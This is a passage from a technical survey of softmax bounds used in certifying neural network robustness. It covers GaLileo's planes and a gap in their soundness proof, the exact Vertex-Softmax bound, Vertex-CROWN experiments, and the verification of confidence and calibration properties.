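$$0.166 + 0.059\,s_1 - 0.022\,(s_2+s_3) \;\le\; a_1 \;\le\; 0.452 + 0.168\,s_1 - 0.084\,(s_2+s_3).$$

The upper plane is below the LSE midpoint plane everywhere in the box. At equal scores, the lower plane is looser than the LSE plane (0.166 compared with 0.216), but it is exact at $(-1, 1, 1)$, where the LSE plane is negative. Both planes stay within the constant bounds because they start from the extreme corners and all slopes are non-negative.

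### A gap in the soundness proof

Both planes are sound on this box, but the published formula does not always give sound planes. For two keys with $s_1$ in $[1.5, 2.5]$ and $s_2$ in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, the first weight is smallest at $(1.5, 0.5)$, where it is 0.731. Either raising $s_1$ by 1 or lowering $s_2$ by 1 increases it to 0.881, so the formula gives a slope of 0.150 in each direction. The lower plane therefore reaches 1.03 at $(2.5, -0.5)$, above the true weight of 0.953.

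The proof assumes that the increases along the edges can be added. But softmax flattens as a weight approaches 1, so after one change has raised the weight by 0.150, the other raises it by only 0.072 more. The proof relies on $f$ being higher once the other variables have risen, but it needs $f$ to rise at least as steeply there, which monotonicity doesn't guarantee.

The paper's general theorem uses the smallest derivative along each edge, which is more conservative but fails for the same reason. With $s_1$ in $[0.1, 0.4]$ and $s_2$ in $[-0.4, -0.1]$, its lower plane reaches 0.6908 at a point where the weight is 0.6900. Similarly, upper planes for small weights can fall below the weight.

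Taking the smallest derivative over the whole box would fix the method, because $f$ then rises at least as fast as the plane along any path from $l$. The fix makes the bound looser: in the first counterexample, the new plane reaches only 0.821. GaLileo's reported radii need to be recomputed with sound slopes before they count as certificates.

### What GaLileo measured

Zhang, Shen and colleagues compared GaLileo with the verifier of Shi and colleagues on transformers with 3 to 12 layers and hidden vectors of length 128 to 512. For each model, they took ten correctly classified sentences of fewer than 32 words and searched for the largest radius around each word that the verifier could certify. The middle columns give the average Euclidean radius at hidden length 128, and the last column gives the range of improvement across all hidden lengths and three distance measures.

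| Dataset | Layers | Shi and colleagues | GaLileo | Improvement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 3 | 0.328 | 0.337 | 1.00 to 1.09 |
| SST | 6 | 0.083 | 0.111 | 1.16 to 1.38 |
| SST | 12 | 0.0037 | 0.0047 | 1.16 to 1.31 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.137 | 0.181 | 1.13 to 1.33 |
| Yelp | 6 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 1.45 to 2.91 |

The abstract gives a maximum of 3.24, but the largest factor in this comparison is 2.91. Both methods took about the same time, roughly 6 seconds per word for three layers and 50 to 75 seconds for twelve. The improvement showed no steady trend with the length of the Yelp reviews.

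Depth affects the radius far more than the choice of softmax bound does here. On SST, GaLileo's radius falls by a factor of about 70 from 3 to 12 layers, while its advantage at 12 layers is at most a factor of 1.31. The Euclidean radius for a small vision transformer trained on MNIST also falls, from 0.0037 with two layers to 0.000029 with four.

They also certified perturbations of several words at once, choosing the words with the smallest individual radii. On a three-layer SST model, the Euclidean radius fell from 0.149 for two words to 0.047 for five.

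A zonotope version of GaLileo had mixed results against DeepT on Yelp. It certified radii about 10% larger with three layers and 2.3 to 3.1 times larger with twelve, in roughly half the time. With six layers, its radii were 2% larger for the sum of absolute changes but 11% and 18% smaller for the other two distances. GaLileo's upper and lower planes generally have different slopes, and making them parallel for a zonotope loosens them.

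Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi supply the missing comparison with Wei and colleagues. The original GaLileo code is not public, so they wrote their own version. They tested it and the LSE bounds on the same kind of synthetic attention problem, with 600 trials for each number of keys, and compared the average lower bound on the margin, where higher is better.

| Keys | LSE: average bound | GaLileo-style: average bound | LSE: certified | GaLileo-style: certified |
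|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.270 | −0.216 | 12.8% | 16.5% |
| 8 | −0.428 | −0.362 | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| 16 | −0.539 | −0.460 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The GaLileo-style planes performed best at every size, which is consistent with the tighter upper plane in the three-key example. On average, they also stayed below the exact minimum over the score box, as sound bounds must, though individual bounds could still have exceeded it. They were much slower in this implementation, taking 19 seconds for the 16-key trials compared with 0.1 seconds for LSE.

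## The exact bound when only score intervals are known

The LSE and GaLileo planes bound each attention weight regardless of how the rest of the network uses it. But when the backward pass of linear bound propagation reaches a softmax, the verifier already has a coefficient $c_j$ for each weight $a_j$ and needs only the minimum of $\sum_j c_j a_j$. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that their method, Vertex-Softmax, computes this minimum exactly over a score box, with little more computation than sorting the coefficients takes.

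With $K$ keys and $s_j$ between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the problem is to minimise

$$F(s) = \sum_{j=1}^K c_j\,a_j(s) = \frac{\sum_j c_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

This is a weighted average of the coefficients. To find the maximum, the verifier negates every coefficient, finds the minimum and negates the result.

### Why the minimum is at a corner

Substituting $y_j = e^{s_j}$ turns the score box into a box of positive numbers, with $y_j$ between $e^{l_j}$ and $e^{u_j}$, and turns $F$ into a ratio of two linear functions. Hold every coordinate except $y_i$ fixed. Let $A$ be the sum of the other terms $c_jy_j$ and $D$ the sum of the other $y_j$. Then

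$$R(y) = \frac{c_i y_i + A}{y_i + D}, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial y_i} = \frac{c_i D - A}{(y_i + D)^2}.$$

The numerator of the derivative does not contain $y_i$, so its sign is the same across the interval. The ratio therefore only rises, only falls or stays constant as $y_i$ increases, and one of the two endpoints gives a ratio at least as small as any point between them. Starting from any minimiser, we can move the coordinates to such endpoints one at a time without increasing the ratio, so the corner reached after $K$ moves is also a minimiser.

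This still leaves $2^K$ corners, which is over a million for 20 keys.

### Why K + 1 corners are enough

Let $\rho$ be the minimum. For every $y$ in the box,

$$R(y) - \rho = \frac{\sum_j (c_j - \rho)\,y_j}{\sum_j y_j} \ge 0.$$

The denominator is positive, so the numerator is never negative, and it is zero at a minimiser. Every minimiser of the ratio therefore also minimises the linear function $\sum_j (c_j - \rho)y_j$, in which each coordinate has its own term. The best $y_j$ is at the upper end of its interval if $c_j < \rho$ and at the lower end if $c_j > \rho$. If $c_j = \rho$, the value of $y_j$ makes no difference.

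Now sort the keys so that $c_1 \le \dots \le c_K$. Some minimiser gives the first $m$ keys their highest scores and the rest their lowest, for some $m$ from 0 to $K$. The $K + 1$ candidates are

$$\tau_m = \frac{\sum_{j \le m} c_j e^{u_j} + \sum_{j > m} c_j e^{l_j}}{\sum_{j \le m} e^{u_j} + \sum_{j > m} e^{l_j}}.$$

Each candidate is the value of $F$ at a corner of the box, and at least one of those corners minimises $F$ over the box, so the smallest candidate is exactly the minimum.

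Ataei gives a shorter explanation using the derivative of $F$ with respect to $s_j$, which is $a_j(c_j - F)$. Raising a key's score moves the average towards that key's coefficient. At the minimum, every key with a coefficient below the average must therefore have its highest score, and every key with a coefficient above it must have its lowest.

### The algorithm

Vertex-Softmax has four steps:

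1. Sort the keys by coefficient.
2. Subtract the largest upper end, $\max_j u_j$, from all the $l_j$ and $u_j$, and take exponentials.
3. Compute running sums of $e^{u_j}$ and $c_je^{u_j}$ from the left, and of $e^{l_j}$ and $c_je^{l_j}$ from the right.
4. Form each $\tau_m$ from these sums and return the smallest.

Sorting takes $O(K\log K)$ time and the other steps take $O(K)$ time. The subtraction in the second step prevents overflow, since in single precision $e^s$ is too large to store once $s$ exceeds about 88.7. The subtraction doesn't change the ratios, because it multiplies each candidate's numerator and denominator by the same factor.

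In the three-key example, with every score in $[-1, 1]$, suppose the coefficients are $(-1, 0, 1)$. The candidates are as follows.

| $m$ | Scores | Value of $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(-1, -1, -1)$ | 0 |
| 1 | $(1, -1, -1)$ | −0.680 |
| 2 | $(1, 1, -1)$ | −0.405 |
| 3 | $(1, 1, 1)$ | 0 |

The exact minimum is $-0.680$. Bounding each weight separately gives the looser bound $-0.787 + 0.063 = -0.724$, because it combines the largest possible $a_1$, which requires the second score to be $-1$, with the smallest possible $a_3$, which requires it to be 1. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 doesn't tighten the bound, since 0.787, 0.150 and 0.063 sum to 1. But no scores in the box produce these weights, because $a_1$ would be 12.4 times $a_3$, while a score difference of at most 2 allows a ratio of at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

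Vertex-Softmax also removes the error in the earlier example where all three values were 5. Every candidate is 5, so both bounds are exactly 5, whereas separate intervals for the weights gave a range from 0.95 to 11.8.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi checked the algorithm against a search of every corner for up to 16 keys. The results agreed to within $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and at 16 keys the algorithm took 0.0004 seconds compared with 0.11 for the search. For strictly sound results, they describe a version that encloses every $\tau_m$ in an outward-rounded interval and returns the smallest lower endpoint, but their large experiments use ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

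### An older version of the same result

The reduction to $K + 1$ candidates was already known in fuzzy set theory, where the degree to which an element belongs to a set can itself be uncertain. *A Direct Approach for Determining the Switch Points in the Karnik-Mendel Algorithm* (Chen, John and colleagues, 2017) states it for a weighted average whose weights each lie in an interval. The average is smallest when the smallest numbers get their largest possible weights and the rest get their smallest, with a single switch point in between. Replacing the weights with exponentials of scores turns this into the softmax problem. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi present the reduction as their contribution, though they acknowledge that the corner property is classical.

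The Karnik-Mendel algorithm finds the switch point by iteration. It starts with a guess for $\rho$, sets each weight to the end of its interval that the guess implies, computes the new average and repeats until nothing changes. *Revisiting Karnik–Mendel Algorithms in the framework of Linear Fractional Programming* (2017) shows that this is an efficient form of Dinkelbach's algorithm, a standard method for minimising ratios. According to Chen and colleagues, the algorithm usually needs two to six iterations in simulations, however many weights there are.

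A verifier could use this iteration instead of the sweep over candidates, but it would have to run the iteration until nothing changes. Each intermediate average is the value of $F$ at some point of the box, so it may be above the minimum, and using it as a lower bound would be unsound.

### The limit of what score intervals allow

Let $G$ be any procedure that depends only on the coefficients and the score intervals, and suppose its result is sound for the whole box:

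$$G(c, l, u) \le F(s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in the score box.}$$

Then

$$G(c, l, u) \le \min_m \tau_m.$$

The result holds because the right-hand side is the value of $F$ at a point of the box, and $G$ cannot exceed $F$ there. It holds for every choice of coefficients and intervals, so no other method with the same information can give a tighter bound on any instance.

Relaxations can match this limit for some coefficients. Over the box in the three-key example, the GaLileo planes happen to give the exact bound of $-0.680$, while the LSE planes give $-0.87$.

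A verifier can reduce the remaining error only by using information that the score intervals don't contain. Linear bound propagation uses some of this information, because it substitutes its planes back to the network's input before minimising. The three correlated scores from earlier, $s_j = 0.9\,\varepsilon_0 + 0.1\,\varepsilon_j$, share most of their variation, but each ranges over $[-1, 1]$, so the correlation doesn't change the exact bound from the box.

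| Lower bound on $a_3 - a_1$ | Independent scores | Correlated scores |
|---|---|---|
| LSE planes, substituted back | −0.87 | −0.42 |
| Vertex-Softmax on the score box | −0.680 | −0.680 |
| True minimum | −0.680 | −0.069 |

When the scores are correlated, the planes give the better certificate even though they are looser over the box. This is because the shared part $\varepsilon_0$ nearly cancels when the verifier adds the planes' coefficients.

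*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* measures the effect of losing this correlation on a related problem, certifying which key receives the most attention. Its method keeps the difference between two scores as a quadratic function of the input. On a small transformer, with 160 queries at each of six perturbation sizes, the method certified about 28 percentage points more queries on average than CROWN.

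### From one row to a margin

A whole attention layer has one softmax for each query position and head. Vertex-CROWN, the verifier that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built around Vertex-Softmax, starts from a lower bound on the margin of the form

$$m(x) \ge b + \sum_i \sum_j a_{ij}(x)\,z_{ij}(x),$$

where $i$ runs over the softmax rows and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of value $j$ to the margin when row $i$ gives it all the attention. These contributions vary with the input. The verifier replaces each by a constant lower bound, which is sound because attention weights are never negative. It then applies Vertex-Softmax to each row, using CROWN's score intervals, and adds the results to $b$.

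Using constants loses the connection between a key's score and its value. Suppose a row has two keys, and the second has score 0 and contributes nothing. The first has score $x$ and contribution $x - 2$, with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. The row then contributes

$$\frac{x - 2}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

which has its minimum of exactly $-1$ at $x = 0$. Vertex-CROWN uses the lowest contribution, $-3$, together with the largest weight, 0.731, and gets $-2.19$. But the first needs $x = -1$ and the second needs $x = 1$.

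Ataei uses a similar two-key example to show that no bound based only on the ranges of scores and values can avoid this loss. If the score and the contribution depended on separate inputs but had these same ranges, the true minimum would be $-2.19$, so a sound lower bound computed from the ranges alone cannot exceed $-2.19$. A tighter bound must relate the scores to the values, as Ataei's conic relaxation does.

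The rest of the network makes the bound looser in two more ways. Vertex-CROWN minimises each row separately, but the worst cases for different rows may require different inputs. The verifier must also put linear bounds on any non-linear layers after attention before it can obtain its coefficients.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured some of these losses on very small networks, using a dense grid of inputs to estimate the true minimum. With one attention row, the average remaining gap was 0.205, of which 0.157 came from the value bounds and 0.048 from treating the scores as independent. In a network with two rows and a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, minimising the rows separately accounted for 0.151 of the 0.379 gap.

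Ordinary CROWN keeps some of the dependence that Vertex-CROWN discards, but its softmax bounds are looser. For networks with layers after the attention, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi therefore compute both bounds for each rival class and keep the larger:

$$L = \max\{L_{\mathrm{CROWN}},\, L_{\mathrm{VC}}\}.$$

Both numbers are sound lower bounds on the same margin, so the larger one is too.

### Synthetic attention rows

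The first comparison uses the same synthetic problems on which the GaLileo-style planes beat the LSE bounds. The attack gap is the average margin found by the best attack minus the average lower bound.

| Keys | LSE: average bound | Vertex-Softmax: average bound | Vertex-Softmax: certified | LSE: attack gap | Vertex-Softmax: attack gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.270 | −0.202 | 18.0% | 0.525 | 0.456 |
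| 8 | −0.428 | −0.337 | 5.3% | 0.589 | 0.497 |
| 16 | −0.539 | −0.428 | 0.7% | 0.632 | 0.521 |
| 32 | −0.587 | −0.466 | 0% | 0.653 | 0.532 |
| 64 | −0.639 | −0.509 | 0% | 0.671 | 0.541 |
| 128 | −0.667 | −0.532 | 0% | 0.677 | 0.543 |

Vertex-Softmax was tighter than LSE at every size. It was also tighter than the GaLileo-style planes at 4, 8 and 16 keys, the only sizes where the comparison included them. It was 2 to 24 times faster than LSE and ran all 600 trials with 128 keys in 0.08 seconds.

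Even so, replacing the LSE bounds with the exact minimum closed only 13% to 20% of the gap to the best attack. The exact minimum removes all error from the softmax step over the given box, so the rest of the gap must come from the score intervals, the value bounds or attacks that missed the true minimum. The score intervals here came from interval arithmetic, which makes them especially wide. The certified share also falls as the number of keys grows because the problems become harder. The average margin under the best attack was 0.25 with 4 keys and 0.01 with 128.

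### Image classifiers

Vertex-CROWN made a much larger difference on small classifiers that split an MNIST digit into patches, apply attention and finish with a linear layer. The binary models distinguish zeros from ones. Percentages are out of the correctly classified test images. The 16-patch binary task used up to 1,000 of these images for each of three trained models, the 49-patch task used 500 for each of two, and the ten-class task used 500 for each of three. Pixels range from 0 to 1.

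| Task | Change per pixel | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, 16 patches | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Binary, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Binary, 16 patches | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Binary, 49 patches | 0.02 | 84.0% | 97.2% |
| Binary, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten classes, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten classes, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

These networks suit the method well because the margin is linear in the attention output and needs no further relaxation. The gain in the second row varied between the three trained models, and resampling them gave a range of 39 to 67 percentage points. The ten-class results remain weak. A certificate there requires a positive lower bound on the margin against nine other classes instead of one, and at 0.02 the average bound was still $-2.9$, up from $-8.9$ with CROWN.

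The next test used complete transformer blocks with a residual connection and a small non-linear network after the attention. Here the percentages are out of the first 100 test images for each of five trained models, and misclassified images count as uncertified. The larger Fashion-MNIST model had an accuracy of 70.8%, the smaller one 67.2% and the CIFAR-10 model only 34.6%.

| Dataset | Change per pixel | CROWN | Larger of the two bounds |
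|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, larger model | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, larger model | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, larger model | 0.03 | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, smaller model | 0.02 | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 0.005 | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

Which bound is more useful depends on the size of the perturbation. On the larger Fashion-MNIST model at 0.01, Vertex-CROWN improved the bound for only 31% of the correctly classified images, so CROWN's own bound was usually at least as tight. At 0.02, Vertex-CROWN improved the bound for 99.7% of them, and it alone certified all 70 images that the combination certified. All of these certified margins were at least $10^{-4}$, so rounding errors are unlikely to have changed the count.

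The combination is slow on complete blocks. On an MNIST model of the same size, it took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN. Sorting and comparing candidates took about 0.0002 seconds of this, and computing the score intervals, value bounds and linear bounds for the later layers took nearly all the rest.

### Slope optimisation and branching

α-CROWN and branch-and-bound can also tighten CROWN's results, at a higher cost. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compared them with Vertex-CROWN on small synthetic attention blocks and on a trained image classifier with a residual connection. They gave the branch-and-bound verifier 600 seconds per instance and counted unfinished runs and errors as uncertified.

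| Network | Perturbation | CROWN | α-CROWN | Branch-and-bound | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 keys, vectors of length 16 | 0.03 | – | 74.2% | – | 74.2% |
| 6 keys, vectors of length 16 | 0.03 | – | 58.3% | – | 59.1% |
| 4 keys, vectors of length 16 | 0.05 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 4 keys, vectors of length 32 | 0.03 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Residual classifier | 0.03 | 31.3% | 41.0% | – | 33.7% |
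| Residual classifier | 0.05 | 0.0% | 6.7% | – | 16.3% |

Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial, and α-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds. Branch-and-bound averaged 268 seconds per trial in one setting and 395 in the other.

The two comparisons with branch-and-bound cover only 24 trials each, so the lead of 62.5% over 50.0% is 15 trials against 12. The result for vectors of length 32 is stronger, because Vertex-CROWN certified every trial that α-CROWN did and six more. Branch-and-bound left most of its uncertified trials undecided, so a longer run might have certified more of them.

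α-CROWN did better on the residual classifier at 0.03, where it raised the average lower bound to $-0.46$, compared with $-2.63$ for Vertex-CROWN. It adjusts slopes throughout the network, while Vertex-CROWN improves only the softmax step. The two methods also combine easily, since taking the larger bound remains sound when α-CROWN replaces CROWN in the maximum.

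## Certifying properties of output probabilities

Comparing logits, the class scores that go into the final softmax, is enough to certify the predicted class but not a property of the probabilities, because each probability depends on every logit. For example, if the top logit in a ten-class network is 2 higher than the second highest, the top class has probability 0.88 when the other eight logits are very low, but only 0.45 when all nine lower logits are equal.

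The probabilities can matter even when the property only concerns which class the network predicts. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) verifies Bayesian networks, whose weights are random. These networks predict the class with the highest softmax probability averaged over the weights, which may not be the class with the highest average logit. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) requires nearby inputs to get the same class anywhere in the input space where the network's highest probability exceeds a threshold. Without the threshold, the requirement would fail at decision boundaries.

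### Multiplying out the denominator

Qin and colleagues put an upper limit on a weighted sum of the output probabilities $p_j$. The softmax denominator is positive, so multiplying by it gives an equivalent condition on the logits $y_j$ with no division:

$$\sum_j d_j\,p_j \le \varepsilon \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_j (d_j - \varepsilon)\,e^{y_j} \le 0.$$

A convex program maximises the left side of the second inequality over the perturbation set, with each exponential relaxed to the region between its chord and its tangents. If the maximum is at most zero, the property holds. A confidence limit $p_t \le \tau$ is the special case with $d_t = 1$, all other $d_j = 0$ and $\varepsilon = \tau$.

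They verified three kinds of softmax property, along with a quadratic one about the energy of a pendulum:

- On CIFAR-10 images, the expected distance in meaning between the true label and the predicted one stays below 0.23.
- When a network reads several handwritten digits and adds them up, the expected error of the sum is at most 1.
- The entropy of the output probabilities is at least 0.1, so the network is never completely certain.

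The table gives the share of test images, in percentage points, for which the verifier found no proof and an attack found no counterexample.

| Property | Change of 2/255 per pixel | Change of 6/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in meaning | under 0.9 | under 0.9 |
| Sum of two digits | 4.2 | 19.9 |
| Sum of three digits | 14.1 | 49.7 |
| Sum of four digits | 26.1 | 51.8 |
| Entropy | 19.9 | about 44 |

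For two digits, the main text of the paper gives smaller gaps than its appendix, under 1.5 and about 13 points. Either way, the relaxation is tight for a weighted sum of probabilities and much looser for the other two properties. The digit sum multiplies probabilities from different images, and Qin and colleagues suspect that these products loosen the relaxation. Entropy also involves products, in this case of exponentials and logits.

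The entropy condition as printed is also stricter than intended. Let $S$ be the softmax denominator, $H$ the entropy and $E$ the required minimum. Multiplying $E - H \le 0$ by $S$ gives $S(E - H) \le 0$, but the printed formula omits a factor of $S$ from one term and so equals $S(E-H) + (S-1)\ln S$. The extra term is never negative, so the printed condition still implies the intended one. If the experiments used the printed condition, it may account for part of the gap.

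The distance property is easier to satisfy than it sounds because it only limits an average distance. The threshold of 0.23 is above the distances within the vehicle and animal groups (at most 0.22) and below those between the groups (at least 0.26). However, "aeroplane" and "cat" are 0.28 apart, so for an image of an aeroplane, a network could give "cat" a probability of 82% and "aeroplane" the rest without violating the property.

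Berrada and colleagues avoid relaxing the exponentials when there are few classes. They subtract a linear function of the logits from the softmax property, maximise the difference exactly over the logit intervals, and bound the linear function separately through the earlier layers. The two bounds add up to a sound upper bound on the property for any choice of linear function, so gradient descent can search for a good one. Unlike in Vertex-Softmax, the maximum may not be at a corner, because of the linear term. Their exact algorithm takes time proportional to $3^K$ for $K$ classes, which is only 59,049 for ten classes.

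They used it to certify detectors that flag an unfamiliar image when its highest probability is low. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. For a large network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with CIFAR-100 images, the guaranteed AUC rose from 0% with bound propagation to 29.5%, while the AUC under attack was 67.4%. A guarantee below 50% doesn't rule out a detector worse than guessing, and in these tests only a small Bayesian network for MNIST had a guarantee above 50%.

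### The worst score of an ensemble

A deep ensemble averages the output probabilities of several separately trained networks to get better estimates of uncertainty. Wei and colleagues bound how bad those estimates can become over a perturbation set. They use two scores, the negative log-likelihood $-\ln p_c$ and the Brier score

$$B = (1 - p_c)^2 + \sum_{k \ne c} p_k^2,$$

where $c$ is the correct class. Lower is better for both. Giving ten classes equal probability scores 2.303 on the log-likelihood and 0.90 on the Brier score.

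The worst log-likelihood occurs where $p_c$ is smallest, so the verifier can minimise $p_c$, which is linear in the probabilities. The Brier score is harder because it is convex, and convex solvers can only maximise concave functions. Wei and colleagues therefore replace each square by its chord. If $p_k$ lies in $[\underline p_k, \overline p_k]$, then

$$p_k^2 \le \underline p_k^2 + (\underline p_k + \overline p_k)(p_k - \underline p_k).$$

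The difference between the two sides is $(\overline p_k - p_k)(p_k - \underline p_k)$, which is at most a quarter of the squared width of the interval. Expanding $(1-p_c)^2$ as $1 - 2p_c + p_c^2$ and applying the chord to every square gives the linear bound

$$B \le 1 - 2p_c + \sum_k \left[\underline p_k^2 + (\underline p_k + \overline p_k)(p_k - \underline p_k)\right].$$

The chords can loosen the bound even if the softmax is exact. For example, with three classes, every logit in $[-1, 1]$, and the first class correct, the worst Brier score is 1.429, at logits $(-1, 1, -1)$, but the linear bound has a maximum of 1.574, at $(-1, 1, 1)$.

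In this bound, the coefficient of $p_c$ is never positive and the coefficients of the other probabilities are never negative. The convex program therefore needs only a lower softmax bound for the correct class and upper softmax bounds for the other classes. It also includes the constant bounds, the constraint that each network's probabilities sum to 1, and a linear relaxation of every ReLU.

Wei and colleagues tested ensembles of five small networks on the first 100 test images of each dataset. The MNIST networks were about 94.5% accurate, and the CIFAR-10 networks were between 28% and 43% accurate. The table's last column gives the average score that an attack reached, and the three columns before it give upper bounds on the average score. The ER and LSE* columns use the lower bounds of those names. Both use the LSE upper bound because the solver did not converge with the ER upper bound.

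| Dataset and score (unperturbed) | Change per pixel | LSE* | ER | Composed lines | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, log-likelihood (0.105) | 2/256 | 0.251 | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.202 |
| | 3/256 | 0.420 | 0.433 | 0.442 | 0.285 |
| | 4/256 | 0.690 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.407 |
| MNIST, Brier (0.048) | 2/256 | 0.131 | 0.134 | 0.138 | 0.061 |
| | 3/256 | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.244 | 0.073 |
| | 4/256 | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.417 | 0.104 |
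| CIFAR-10, log-likelihood (1.538) | 2/256 | 2.028 | 2.014 | 2.118 | – |
| | 3/256 | 2.474 | 2.433 | 2.569 | – |
| | 4/256 | 3.013 | 2.940 | 3.087 | – |
| CIFAR-10, Brier (0.690) | 2/256 | 0.920 | 0.917 | 0.971 | – |
| | 3/256 | 1.120 | 1.114 | 1.170 | – |
| | 4/256 | 1.329 | 1.324 | 1.367 | – |

The curved bounds improve on the composed lines in every row, but only slightly. Most of the CIFAR-10 bounds are too loose to be useful. All the Brier bounds, and the log-likelihood bounds from 3/256 upwards, are worse than the score for giving every class equal probability, so they don't guarantee that the ensemble does better than a prediction that ignores the image.

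The curved bounds also take longer to compute. On one CPU, the time per image rose from 10.9 to about 92 seconds on MNIST and from 19.5 to about 95 seconds on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues attribute part of this to using a general-purpose solver without adapting it to the problem. Bounding each network separately and averaging the results cut the MNIST time to about 43 seconds. The resulting log-likelihood bound was slightly looser, at 0.712 instead of 0.690 for 4/256, because each network could then have a different worst input.

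*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) bounds calibration, meaning how well a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. The paper derives a formula for the worst Brier score. It gives only approximate bounds on the expected calibration error, another common measure, using a mixed-integer program.

### A grammar of confidence conditions

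Many verifiers accept only linear conditions on a network's outputs. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, translate confidence conditions into that form. In their grammar, a basic condition is either a linear inequality between logits or a comparison of one class's probability with a constant. Users can combine these conditions with "and" and "or".

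One property they express this way is relaxed robustness, which allows a misclassification if the network's confidence in it is below a threshold. In one CIFAR-10 example, a small perturbation changed the prediction from "horse" with 86% confidence to "deer" with 24%. Strong robustness also requires the confidence in the correct class to stay above a threshold. A network whose confidence in "ship" fell from 96% to 22% would violate it, even though the prediction was still "ship". A smoothness property limits how much the confidence can rise or fall.

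The translation uses only the lead $g$ of class $t$ over its strongest rival. With $m$ classes, the softmax denominator contains at least one rival term as large as $e^{y_t - g}$ and at most $m-1$ of them, so

$$\frac{1}{1 + (m-1)e^{-g}} \;\le\; p_t \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}.$$

Showing that $g < \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$ is enough to prove $p_t < \tau$, and showing that $g > \ln\frac{(m-1)\tau}{1-\tau}$ is enough to prove $p_t > \tau$. Both conditions on $g$ are combinations of linear comparisons between logits.

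These tests are sound but can reject inputs that satisfy the original condition. If the test for $p_t < \tau$ fails, the lower bound above guarantees only that

$$p_t \ge \frac{\tau}{\tau + (m-1)(1-\tau)}.$$

The table gives this value, the lowest confidence at which the test can fail.

| Number of classes | $\tau$ = 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 30.8% | 50.0% | 67.9% |
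| 43 | 3.4% | 8.7% | 17.6% | 31.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 0.40% | 0.89% | 1.9% |

The test is exact for two classes and very conservative for a thousand. The test in the other direction, for confidence above a threshold, is similarly conservative. With ten classes and a threshold of 40%, it can fail when the true confidence is as high as 85.7%.

Athavale and colleagues start from the same two inequalities but keep the sigmoids and approximate them with line segments. Their error bound is $(m-2)/(\sqrt{m-1}+1)^2$ plus twice the error of the segments. The first term, the largest distance between the two sigmoids, is already 0.5 for ten classes. Afzal and colleagues fix the threshold in advance, so they don't need the segments, but their method still loses information about how many rivals are close.

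For a single network, a convex solver could avoid this loss when proving an upper limit on confidence. The condition $p_t < \tau$ is equivalent to

$$y_t - \ln\sum_{j\ne t} e^{y_j} < \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau},$$

and the left side is concave in the logits, so the solver can maximise it without relaxing the softmax. Proving that confidence stays above a threshold means minimising the same concave function, which is hard in general.

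### Turning the condition into extra layers

Relaxed robustness with ten classes produces about a hundred linear comparisons joined by "and" and "or". Afzal and colleagues encode them as extra ReLU layers, so the verifier only has to bound one output. For example, several linear expressions are all at most zero exactly when the sum of their ReLUs is zero. Zero therefore means true for an "and", but an "or" needs a positive signal for true, so the encoding subtracts the signal from a small constant whenever "and" and "or" alternate. A parameter $\eta$, set to 0.0001, controls the resulting error, which can produce false counterexamples but not false proofs.

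The experiments covered 8,870 verification problems on networks with up to 138 million parameters. On MNIST, the paper's encoding was faster than encoding the same conditions directly for Marabou, an exact solver, and running it with αβ-CROWN was faster still. Raising the confidence threshold generally produced more proofs of relaxed robustness. However, the high thresholds were a weak test on MNIST because the networks' confidence was below 57% on every original image.

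On 45 problems for networks that read traffic signs, the verifier found 42 counterexamples and no proofs at every threshold up to 98%. One perturbation made a network read an 80 km/h sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence. On the largest network, an ImageNet classifier, 11 of 18 problems timed out at every threshold, although each involved only one wrong class.

Complex conditions can also be harder to prove even when logically weaker. One variant in the grammar accepts a perturbed image if either its top class or its top two classes stay the same. Every image that satisfies ordinary robustness also satisfies this condition. Yet on CIFAR-10, the share of instances proved fell from 72.1% to 51.5%, and the share that timed out rose from 13.4% to 39.3%.

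Athavale and colleagues verified properties over the whole input space, but only for networks with up to 50 neurons. They asked whether changing a person's ethnicity could change the output of a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. Finding a counterexample with confidence above 99% took 26 seconds, and proving that none existed above 99.9% took 171 minutes.

### Tighter softmax bounds at the output and inside attention

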